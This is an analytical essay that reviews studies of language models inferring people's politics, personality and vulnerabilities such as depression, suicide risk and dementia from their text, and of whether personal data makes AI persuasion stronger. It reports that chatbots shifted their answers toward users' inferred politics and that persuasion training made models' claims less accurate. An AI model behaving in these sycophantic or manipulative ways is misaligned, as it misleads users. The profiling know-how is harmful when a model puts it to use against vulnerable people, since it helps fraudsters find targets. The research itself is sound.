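A test that included moderates gave much weaker results. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models that can search the web only usernames from X, formerly Twitter. The 1,384 users had placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in a 2018 survey. Of the original sample, 43% lived in Britain, 18% in the United States, and most of the others in Canada, Spain, Italy and Portugal. The researchers merged the three middle answers into one moderate group, leaving three possible answers.

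GPT-4o correctly inferred the politics of 59% of the users, and o3, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning, did so for about 42%. Accuracy was lower for politics than for the other three traits in this test. GPT-4o got 78% right on gender and 72% on age. It was significantly less accurate on the politics of conservatives than on the politics of liberals or moderates. When it received a link to the profile instead of the username, its accuracy on politics fell to 34%, about the same as random guessing among three answers.

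Always answering "moderate" might have matched even the 59%, since the merged group covered everyone who was not strongly committed and so was probably the largest. However, the answers were seven years old when the models made their guesses, and some people will have changed their minds since, which would make the models look less accurate than they were.

Conversations with a chatbot are another source of everyday text. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students, ten of them moderates, use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as coursework, recipes and travel. Two models then each wrote a short description of every student's politics based on these conversations. The students rated 71% of GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions and 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's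 as at least somewhat accurate.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the scores above, because a cautious paragraph is easier to agree with than a party label. The models could also decline to guess, and they declined far more often for politics than for personality. When they declined to guess someone's politics, the conversations typically contained nothing about politics. A test that requires an answer doesn't identify these cases.

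Mistakes about individuals matter less when the aim is to describe a population. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* describes a method in which a language model reads X accounts and records each person's likely demographic traits and voting behaviour. The researchers then adjust the results to match the make-up of the electorate. In such a poll, a Republican mislabelled as a Democrat can cancel out a Democrat mislabelled as a Republican, but if those labels were used in social scoring, both people's scores would be wrong.

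### Other countries and more than two parties

Lee and colleagues used only American data in English. The strongest results from elsewhere concern politicians. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) had GPT-4 identify a politician's affiliation from a single message on X. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time in the United States, and it beat human coders and trained classifiers in every country and language tested. Törnberg found that it could interpret unspoken references that the trained classifiers missed. But politicians' posts are usually about politics and often meant to show which side they are on, so the result is closer to a best case than an estimate for ordinary users.

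Schneider and colleagues built a system that places a text on a scale from left (−1) to right (1), based on how far Germany's six main parties would agree with it. They trained 13 language models on parliamentary speeches, using the recorded applause and heckling to work out which parties agreed with each statement, and on the parties' official answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide. Each party has an arrow that points left, right or somewhere between. For a new text, the model estimates each party's agreement, and the system scales the arrows by those estimates and adds them up. The direction of the combined arrow gives the text's position.

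The best model predicted the political origin of 86% of tweets by members of the German parliament when it had at least 100 words of text. High accuracy is therefore possible in a country with more than two parties, at least for politicians' tweets about politics and a model trained for that country. Schneider and colleagues note that translating American training data is not enough, because a left-wing opinion in the United States may differ a good deal from one in Germany.

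Language models can also make systematic errors within a multi-party system. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a language model's placement of Swiss members of parliament with their voting records. The model placed the small centrist groups fairly well, but it put Social Democrats further to the right than their votes did. It was also worse at telling Social Democrats apart from one another than at telling apart members of other groups.

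A general chatbot may also apply American assumptions to people who live elsewhere. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it unrelated questions. ChatGPT's answers varied with the politics it had inferred and mostly reflected American views, though it had not been told the user's country. For example, it recommended going to church. A model that treats religious belief as a sign of conservatism might misjudge a churchgoing socialist in Portugal.

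### Newer models

Lee and colleagues tested two models, both from 2024. Tests of later models use different people and questions, so they don't show how much accuracy on the original task has changed. o3 came out after GPT-4o but did worse at inferring the politics of X users, so newer models are not always better at this.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six deployed systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, in 7,500 scripted conversations. The scripted users stated opinions that revealed their politics, asked about a topic such as abortion or Catalan independence, and then asked the system to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems did infer an overall ideology, but the stated opinions were much plainer clues than a comment about a car.

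This study shows more about what chatbots do with such a guess. On abortion, OpenAI's system moved its answers towards the views of every kind of user, while xAI's Grok did so only for conservatives. Grok made the same adjustment on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect with their students. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, the student rated its explanations of political issues as closer to their own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The researchers had asked the model only to explain one policy on a given issue, without mentioning the student's politics.

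## Inferring personality from text

Researchers usually check a model's estimate of someone's personality against a questionnaire score, which, unlike a record of party affiliation, is itself an estimate. Published correlations between language models' estimates and these scores range from below zero to above 0.7. They depend heavily on what people were writing or talking about, how long the questionnaire was, and whether the researchers had trained the model for the task.

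### The Big Five and their questionnaires

A person can be high, low or anywhere in between on each of the Big Five traits. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues) defines openness as curiosity, imagination and willingness to try new things. Conscientiousness is how organised, responsible and attentive to detail someone is, and extraversion is how outgoing and energetic they are. Agreeableness covers cooperation, trust and kindness, and neuroticism covers anxiety and mood swings.

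A questionnaire lists statements such as "I get stressed out easily". People rate how well each one describes them, usually from 1 to 5, and their score for a trait is their average rating of that trait's statements. Some of the questionnaires in these studies have 100 statements. The shortest, the BFI-10, has ten, two for each trait.

As the study of Facebook Likes found, people don't answer a questionnaire the same way every time. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of about 0.79 between two sittings of a 44-item Czech questionnaire, two months apart. Shorter questionnaires are less reliable. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports how consistently 518 Americans answered the two BFI-10 statements for each trait. On the usual index, where 1 means perfect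 consistency, consistency was 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness.

This noise lowers a model's measured accuracy even if its estimates are good. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the correlation with the true trait multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. If the reliability is 0.43, a model that estimated everyone's openness perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.66. With a reliability of 0.69, it could reach 0.83. These limits are rough because the consistency of two answers is a crude measure of reliability.

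A questionnaire is also a self-report. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) calls checking a model against one "inherently circular", because nobody can observe true personality directly. Derner and colleagues also asked someone close to each participant to fill in the questionnaire about that participant, but still used the participant's own answers as the ground truth. Most of the correlations below therefore show how well a model reproduces people's views of themselves.

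### Facebook posts and essays

Peters and Matz tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the status updates of 1,000 adults who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire through a Facebook app. The models rated each person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20. They did this three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26). A model with a correlation of 0.29 puts a person on the correct side of average about 59 times in 100. Earlier models trained specifically on such posts had averaged 0.37, so the general models came fairly close without training for the task.

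Two later studies found nearly the same thing but judged it very differently, partly because they used different measures. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, gave GPT-4o tweets by 294 people and essays by 2,347 psychology students, who had written down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. They called the best correlations, 0.25 to 0.29, "remarkable" for a model with no training for the task. Popa, Cola and colleagues, in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, used almost the same essays but asked only whether each writer was high or low on a trait. They described the models' accuracy as close to random guessing. GPT-4's best average accuracy on the essays was 58%, which is about what a correlation of 0.25 should produce.

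The Facebook results are harder to reconcile. Popa and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral on status updates from 250 users of the same app that Peters and Matz had drawn on, and found correlations mostly below 0.1. With 250 people, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Users in this smaller sample averaged about 40 updates each, so the models had much less text. But Peters and Matz found that accuracy was close to its maximum well before 200 updates. Their use of batches and repeated ratings may also have improved their accuracy.

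In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) ran 135 tests of whether a language model could tell if a text showed a given personality trait. The tests combined five models (GPT-4 and four small open-weight ones), three collections of text, five traits and two styles of prompt. Only 13 tests reached an F1 score of 0.5 for both "present" and "absent", which is a low bar. One collection consisted of single Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words, which is very little evidence of anyone's character. Di Cursi and colleagues put the usual accuracy of older, specially trained systems at around 60%, and consider some published figures of about 80% inflated.

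### Diaries, interviews and guided chats

Ordinary prompting has produced its best results on transcripts of people talking freely. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used daily video diaries from one group and spontaneous streams of thought from another, more than 160 people in all. Seven commercial models read the transcripts and predicted how each person would answer personality questions. The average of the seven models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings better than the scores of single models did. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) gives the correlation for the streams of thought as 0.415. The models' scores also predicted participants' emotions, stress and social behaviour in daily life, and whether they had a mental health diagnosis.

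The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends and family do. The study based this comparison on established figures for how well other people's ratings agree with self-ratings, and did not collect ratings from the participants' own friends or relatives. The established figures vary, and the 0.49 that Youyou and colleagues found for Facebook friends in 2015 is higher than 0.415.

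Interviews produced much weaker results. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 555 interviews from earlier studies of how people cope with stress. The participants included firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or traumatic events, and first-year students. They described the previous day and then experiences such as a frightening event, for up to three minutes each. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on interviews with the 518 people who had complete BFI-10 scores.

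The highest correlation between a model's estimates and people's own answers was 0.27, which GPT-4.1 mini reached on a single statement, "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Every model's estimates correlated negatively with people's answers on "is outgoing, sociable".

The researchers had removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts, which may have made them harder to interpret. But Zhu and colleagues kept the interviews in conversational form in their 2026 paper, and GPT-5 mini still reached only 0.16 for conscientiousness and between −0.09 and 0.07 for the other traits.

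The two papers and Wright's study differ in several ways. Zhu and colleagues point to the interview questions, which steered people towards particular experiences, while Wright's participants could talk about whatever was on their minds. Averaging seven models cancels out some of their errors. The short questionnaire must have lowered the interview results, but it can't explain the whole gap. By the formula above, its noise would reduce a correlation of 0.415 to about 0.35 for conscientiousness, still more than twice what GPT-5 mini achieved.

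A chatbot can also ask questions that bring out personality. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people each hold 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions such as what they had needed to get done that week and how it went. A model then scored each person's traits from all 20 chats. The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

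Participants rated the profile from the chat and the profile from the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two matched only moderately. A profile that seems accurate to the person it describes may therefore still be a poor estimate.

### Recurring errors

Models often overestimate traits. In the 2025 interview study, they gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, they placed as many as almost 300 more people in the high group than the questionnaire did. Derner and colleagues found a similar "positivity bias" when GPT-3.5 rated short letters by 155 Czech writers.

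But the direction of the error varies. Peters and Matz found that both of their models underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated neuroticism. This may be because a model starts from a default idea of what people are like, so its error depends on how the group rates itself. The interviewees had rated themselves rather low, at 2.6 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for conscientiousness. Wigler and colleagues had models write life stories with no assigned personality, then scored the stories. They concluded that models do have defaults, and that these come from the training that makes them behave as assistants.

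Adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the correlation, but it does change who passes a fixed cut-off. Piastra and Catellani found the opposite problem in GPT-4o's openness scores for the Twitter users, which were close to the users' self-ratings but negatively correlated with them. Both sets of scores were mostly high, so the model looked accurate even though it couldn't tell more open users from less open ones.

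Some models also bunch their estimates in the middle. In the 2025 interview study, Llama gave more moderate scores when told to reason step by step. Its estimates for three traits were then never more than one category away from the person's own rating. With only low, moderate and high to choose from, a model can achieve that by answering "moderate" every time. But when the models rated the ten individual BFI-10 statements, they chose the neutral answer too rarely and the extremes too often.

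A model can also be consistent but wrong. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on interviews with 50 people, shuffling the order of the text. Its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly across the three runs, but in the full sample they correlated with self-ratings at only 0.25. A recruiter who gets the same answer twice from a chatbot therefore can't assume it is correct.

The model's stated confidence isn't much of a guide to accuracy either. Piastra and Catellani found that GPT-4o was more confident when it gave higher trait scores, but those scores were no more accurate. When they gave it fewer tweets, the correlations fell towards zero while its confidence stayed fairly high. Its most confident guesses about political party, however, were its most accurate.

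Estimates also depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 classified Facebook users' extraversion correctly 43% of the time when Popa and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no label, and 59% when they asked it to play the user and rate summary statements. Di Cursi and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one that described each trait and listed related adjectives. With the short prompt, Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gave no usable answer for about 80% of the essays. The longer prompt fixed that, but it made models more likely to label a trait as present.

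Some errors come from mistaking a temporary state for a lasting trait. One interviewee had just had a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and the model rated their extraversion at 4.5, whereas their own rating was 2.0. Profiling someone from a few weeks of posts written during a divorce or a new job carries the same risk.

In Peters and Matz's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, although they ranked people within each sex about equally well. GPT-3.5 was also less accurate for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4 was not.

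### More text, newer models and training

Models' personality estimates improve with more text, up to a point. When GPT-4.1 mini read the first 100 words of an interview, its correlations were below 0.06 for most traits. With 1,000 words they rose to as much as 0.22, and the full transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 words, did no better. In a study of Chinese counselling sessions that Di Cursi and colleagues summarise, models needed at least 30% of a conversation to give stable estimates.

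Asking a model to reason step by step made little difference to accuracy in the interview studies. It also made the models disagree with one another more, perhaps because each produced a different explanation of the same evidence.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models infer personality better. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on all five traits in Peters and Matz's study, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant. GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than the older GPT-4.1 mini. Both are small models, so the weak interview results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

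Training a model on people whose scores are known makes the largest difference. One method is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and fit a regression that predicts trait scores from those numbers. Another is fine-tuning, which continues the training of the language model itself on such examples. Zhu and colleagues tried both on the interviews, using 414 people for training and 104 for testing. The table compares their two fine-tuning runs with zero-shot results from three studies, giving the correlation for each trait:

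| Trait | Facebook posts, GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | Guided chats, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Matšenas and colleagues) | Interviews, GPT-5 mini, zero-shot (Zhu and colleagues) | Interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned twice (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
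| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

No single trait is the easiest to infer in every dataset. Openness was the easiest on Facebook but the hardest in the fine-tuned interview results, possibly because the ten-item questionnaire measured it so poorly. The best regression on embeddings reached 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness. Fine-tuning smaller open models helped much less, with a best result of 0.35.

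The high fine-tuned scores may not carry over to other people. The test set was small, and the researchers split the participants into training and test sets only once. The interviews came from five quite different groups, who were asked partly different questions. If firefighters rated themselves differently from students on average, a model could recognise a firefighter's interview and predict a typical firefighter's score without telling one firefighter from another. The published correlations pool all the groups, so they don't rule this out. A regression trained on 82 people also did about as well as one trained on all 414, which would make sense if it relied on a few coarse differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the regression's untuned settings may be responsible.

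Another reason for caution is that Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, found only correlations below 0.26 using the same interviews, the same OpenAI embedding model and the same kind of regression as the later paper. The later paper reported correlations of 0.48 for conscientiousness and 0.45 for agreeableness. A different choice of test participants may account for some of the gap.

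Maharjan and colleagues also found that a network trained on embeddings of Reddit posts beat GPT-4o's zero-shot estimates by an average of 45%. But they treated 935,102 posts by fewer than 1,600 people as separate cases, so posts by the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. The network may therefore have learned to recognise particular writers.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found an advantage for training. Agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the models more, and zero-shot models did worst.

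### What makes a text revealing

Models can infer personality accurately when a text expresses it strongly. Wigler and colleagues took questionnaire scores from 290 real people, had one model turn each person's scores into a description, and had another write a long life-story interview in that character. A third model, given only the interview, then estimated the scores. Its estimates correlated with the original scores at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion.

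These stories are much easier to score than human writing because a model wrote them to display a particular personality, and another model is likely to recognise the signs the first one chose. Real people mention their traits only in passing and don't always act in character. Much of the difficulty of scoring human writing therefore seems to come from how little it reveals, though the models' shared habits also make the stories easier to score.

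How much a conversation reveals about personality depends partly on its purpose. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. When the chatbot was assigned to assess personality, its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at about 0.45 on average. Its estimates were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant, which is closer to how most people use chatbots. Research that Wigler and colleagues cite also found that estimates were more accurate when the questions prompted people to say things relevant to the trait.

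A profiler can therefore expect moderate accuracy, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, when people talk freely about themselves or answer well-chosen questions, especially if the profiler averages several models' estimates or uses a model trained on similar people. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 are more realistic for ordinary posts. An estimate based on a single short post, or on an account of one unusual event, may be no better than a guess.

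## Detecting vulnerabilities and using them to influence people

Some vulnerabilities are lasting, such as an intellectual disability or dementia. Someone who learns that a person has dementia can use that knowledge for years. Debt, grief and loneliness usually pass, and depression can come and go. Grief may show in what a person writes this month but not next spring, so an estimate of it soon goes out of date. While the estimate is accurate, however, it also shows when the person is easiest to sway.

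Medical researchers judge a screening test by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. Either number means little alone, because a test that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

### Depression and trauma

One of the hardest tests uses the same 555 interviews about stressful experiences that researchers used to study personality. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms. Trained clinicians also gave each person a structured diagnostic interview, and identified major depression in 81 people and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 125. In *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini and a small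 version of Llama 3 read the transcripts and answer yes or no for each disorder.

Other researchers have used more personal text, with questionnaires as the ground truth. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological test in which 1,064 Korean psychiatric patients completed unfinished sentences about themselves and other people. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, including one of diaries that 91 people kept for two weeks and one of 1,295 mothers' accounts of childbirth.

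The table compares results for models that had no training for the task. Most of the papers report accuracy but not specificity, so most of the specificities are inferred from the published figures.

| Text | Condition | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Depression (diagnosis) | GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 96% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Interviews | Depression (diagnosis) | Llama 3 8B | 94% | 10% | Zhu and colleagues |
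| Interviews | PTSD (diagnosis) | GPT-4.1 mini | 19% | 99% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Completed sentences | Depression (questionnaire) | GPT-4o | 90% | 54% | Lho and colleagues |
| Completed sentences | High suicide risk (questionnaire) | GPT-4o | 69% | 78% | Lho and colleagues |
| Diaries | Depression (questionnaire) | GPT-3.5 | 93% | 76% | Morales Gil and colleagues |
| Childbirth accounts | PTSD (questionnaire) | GPT-3.5 | 20% | 99% | Morales Gil and colleagues |

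GPT-4.1 mini was right about depression for 86.5% of the interviewees, but answering "no" every time would have scored 85.4%. It missed about seven in ten of the people with depression, while Llama 3 flagged nearly everyone. Ratings of the same transcripts therefore depended heavily on the choice of model, which fits the conclusion in the title of *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026).

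A follow-up study, *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), suggests why so many cases went unnoticed. It examined the short explanations that GPT-4.1 mini gave for its answers. When the model missed a case of PTSD, its explanation mentioned more symptoms on average than when it caught one (6.3 against 4.7). In the missed anxiety cases, the explanations also referred more often to coping, support from others or normal functioning. The model seems to have mistaken coping for being well, though its explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers. It may be more likely to miss people who hide their distress well.

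The same study tested five models, including GPT-5 mini. They correctly judged whether someone had any current mental disorder between 57% and 65% of the time, and about half of the interviewees had one. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than all five and might do better.

Reviews report higher figures. Morales Gil and colleagues give sensitivities of 84% to 93% and specificities of 80% to 96% for language models on depression and anxiety. That range excludes the childbirth study, and some of the better results come from text that nearly states what the model has to predict. In one study of 51 people, for example, researchers based the interview on a social anxiety scale, then had GPT-4 predict the score on another social anxiety questionnaire.

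Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, pooled eight studies and found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77% for GPT-4. But they also calculated that the sensitivity found in a new study would probably fall between 2% and 100%, so the pooled average is of little use to someone choosing a model for a particular kind of text.

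### Suicide risk

Studies of suicide risk measure different things as ground truth. Lho and colleagues used a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) instead used what teenagers typed on their phones, from messages to web searches. Trained staff read 171,468 entries by 22 teenagers and marked 749 as suicide-related.

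Given a few examples, GPT-4o mini found 86% of those entries, with a specificity above 98%. Such entries are so rare that almost two thirds of the ones it flagged were still false alarms. A word list the researchers adapted to teenage slang found just as many of the entries and raised fewer false alarms.

Detecting suicide-related language also doesn't reliably identify who is at risk. In a larger group of teenagers, staff judged that only about 14.5% of the suicide-related entries expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal intention or act. About 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and others expressed concern for a friend or described the past. The odds of using such language were only about a third higher for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which is too small a difference to pick out individuals.

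The strictest way to test these predictions is to compare them with what people later did. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled 53 studies of systems that predicted suicides or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. These systems were trained to make such predictions, so the results don't show what a general language model can do from a few messages.

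Clinicians also find it hard to identify people with suicide plans. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 identified 62% of such people and clinicians identified 53%. When clinicians predicted a plan, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4.

### Cognitive impairment

Most tests for dementia ask people to describe a standard picture of a domestic scene in which a child is stealing biscuits. *Automated Detection of Early‐Stage Dementia Using Large Language Models* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2025) reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 95% on transcripts of these descriptions. The best model was BERT, an older kind of language model, which beat GPT-4. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques* summarises a study of 55 stroke survivors who talked to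 a virtual agent, in which sensitivity was 75% and specificity 73%, checked against clinical assessments. The review also notes that one of the picture studies did not match its groups for age and education. Without that matching, a classifier can score well by recognising how older or less educated people talk.

Medical records give better results. According to Morales Gil and colleagues, a combination of GPT-4, Llama 2 and trained classifiers found 94% of the passages that indicated cognitive impairment, with a specificity of 99.6%. Researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham had five AI agents debate the notes of 200 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes* reports that the agents reached over 90% of expert-level accuracy without human help. But doctors and nurses wrote those notes and may already have recorded that a patient was forgetful,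 whereas a scammer with a few emails from an elderly stranger has much less information.

In one small study, 30 participants, 57% of whom had some cognitive impairment, chatted with a bot called Celia. When asked directly who was impaired, ChatGPT was right 57% to 61% of the time, which is little or no better than labeling everyone impaired. A trained classifier that used features extracted by a language model reached 98%, though a result from 30 people may not carry over to others.

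### Gambling and debt

The evidence on gambling comes mainly from betting records. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes a study that matched online casino players' deposits, stakes and frequency of play with their own reports of gambling problems. Two algorithms reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.67. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, the better algorithm could identify about two thirds of the problem gamblers while wrongly flagging a third of the others.

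Detection from text is developing through competitions. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which teams had to classify users as being at high or low risk of gambling disorder as early as possible. They also had to distinguish between problems with betting, online gaming, financial trading and loot boxes, which are random rewards that players pay for in video games.

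Tests on debt are much harder to find. GPT-4 did worst at inferring income from Reddit profiles, and income is only a rough guide to money trouble, since people on good salaries also fall behind on loans. When someone posts on a forum about a final demand for payment, a model doesn't have to infer the problem because the post states it.

### Why self-labelled forum posts flatter the results

Researchers without access to patients often collect posts from social media users who have written something like "I was diagnosed with depression last year", add a comparison group who have not, and train or test a model to separate the two. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) found in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* that language models not trained for the task did well at telling depressed from non-depressed writing in such posts but struggled to tell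 how severe the depression was.

One would expect that pattern from a model that recognises talk about depression. People who announce a diagnosis tend to write about medication, therapists and bad weeks, especially if the posts come from a support forum. People who are depressed and tell nobody end up in the comparison group, where calling them healthy counts as a correct prediction. Nobody has checked the announced diagnoses, and some will be old, mistaken or invented.

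The comparison group also tends to be unusually easy to distinguish, because its members are often discussing something unrelated. In a clinic, by contrast, most people who turn out not to have depression are still there because something is wrong. A high score on people who advertise a trait is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on other people. Accuracy on political views likewise fell sharply outside carefully selected users.

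Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that models trained on Reddit often do worse on Twitter or on clinical text. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* found an average accuracy of 84% for models trained on structured clinical interviews, in which the interviewer asks about mood, and 70% for free conversation between patients and therapists. Leung and colleagues excluded social media data that had no link to a clinical setting.

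### Does knowing a trait help to persuade someone?

A profile is more useful to a manipulator if it helps change what the person thinks or does. Two well-known experiments from 2025 seem to give conflicting results on whether profiles do this.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a set proposition online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

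When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds that a participant would end up closer to its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked the data. If the two would otherwise have been equally persuasive, GPT-4 won about 64 times in 100. Without the data, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the human opponents.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received information about the participant or had extra training in how to use it. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by less than half a percentage point. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased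 that effect by up to 27%. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) reached a similar result with single messages. GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people, some tailored to their demographic details and politics. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

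Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model that had personal data with the same model without it, which isolates the effect of the data. Salvi's 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4, which had personal data, with a person who had none, so it also includes any advantage GPT-4 has as a debater. Later papers sometimes blur this difference. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

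Sample size also matters. Salvi and colleagues divided their 900 participants among 12 conditions, and the true increase in odds was plausibly anywhere from 26% to 161%. An experiment of that size could not detect an effect of half a percentage point and can easily exaggerate a modest one.

Tailoring a message to someone's age or party affiliation can also add only so much. A strong general argument already persuades most of the people it could persuade, and knowing that a man is 45 and votes Conservative does little to show which argument would work better on him. Tailoring can help more when the general message is weaker. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly contrasts GPT-4's win over human debaters with large studies in which personal data added little to strong generic prompts.

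Experiments also differ in what they count as persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only seven studies, yet their measures included changes of attitude, intentions, compliance and how effective people thought a message was. An effect on one measure may not appear on another. In experiments on charitable giving that *Sensed but Not Told* describes, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect how much they gave. A tailored message that people rate as more convincing may therefore have no greater effect on what they do.

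On balance, the evidence favours Hackenburg's conclusion that, for political opinions, demographic data adds a little persuasive effect and most of it comes from a capable model with a good general strategy. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models also outperformed people in donation appeals, at every level of personalisation.

The result may not extend to vulnerabilities, because neither team gave its models information about them. The fact that someone was widowed last month or owes money to three lenders is a different kind of information from their age group. It could also be useful without tailoring the message. A lender that knows who is desperate can send all of them the same advertisement for an expensive loan, just as the retailer that predicted pregnancies profited by choosing whom to contact and when. Experiments that randomise the wording of a message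 do not measure the advantage of choosing who receives it. Researchers could hardly measure that advantage directly, since they would have to exploit people in distress.

### The same detection for help and for harm

The detection that lets a crisis line answer its most urgent messages first also lets a fraudster find people who are lonely or confused. In their instruction for depression, Zhu and colleagues told the model that it was assisting mental health professionals. Anyone can type that sentence, and the model's answer does not depend on whether the user is a professional.

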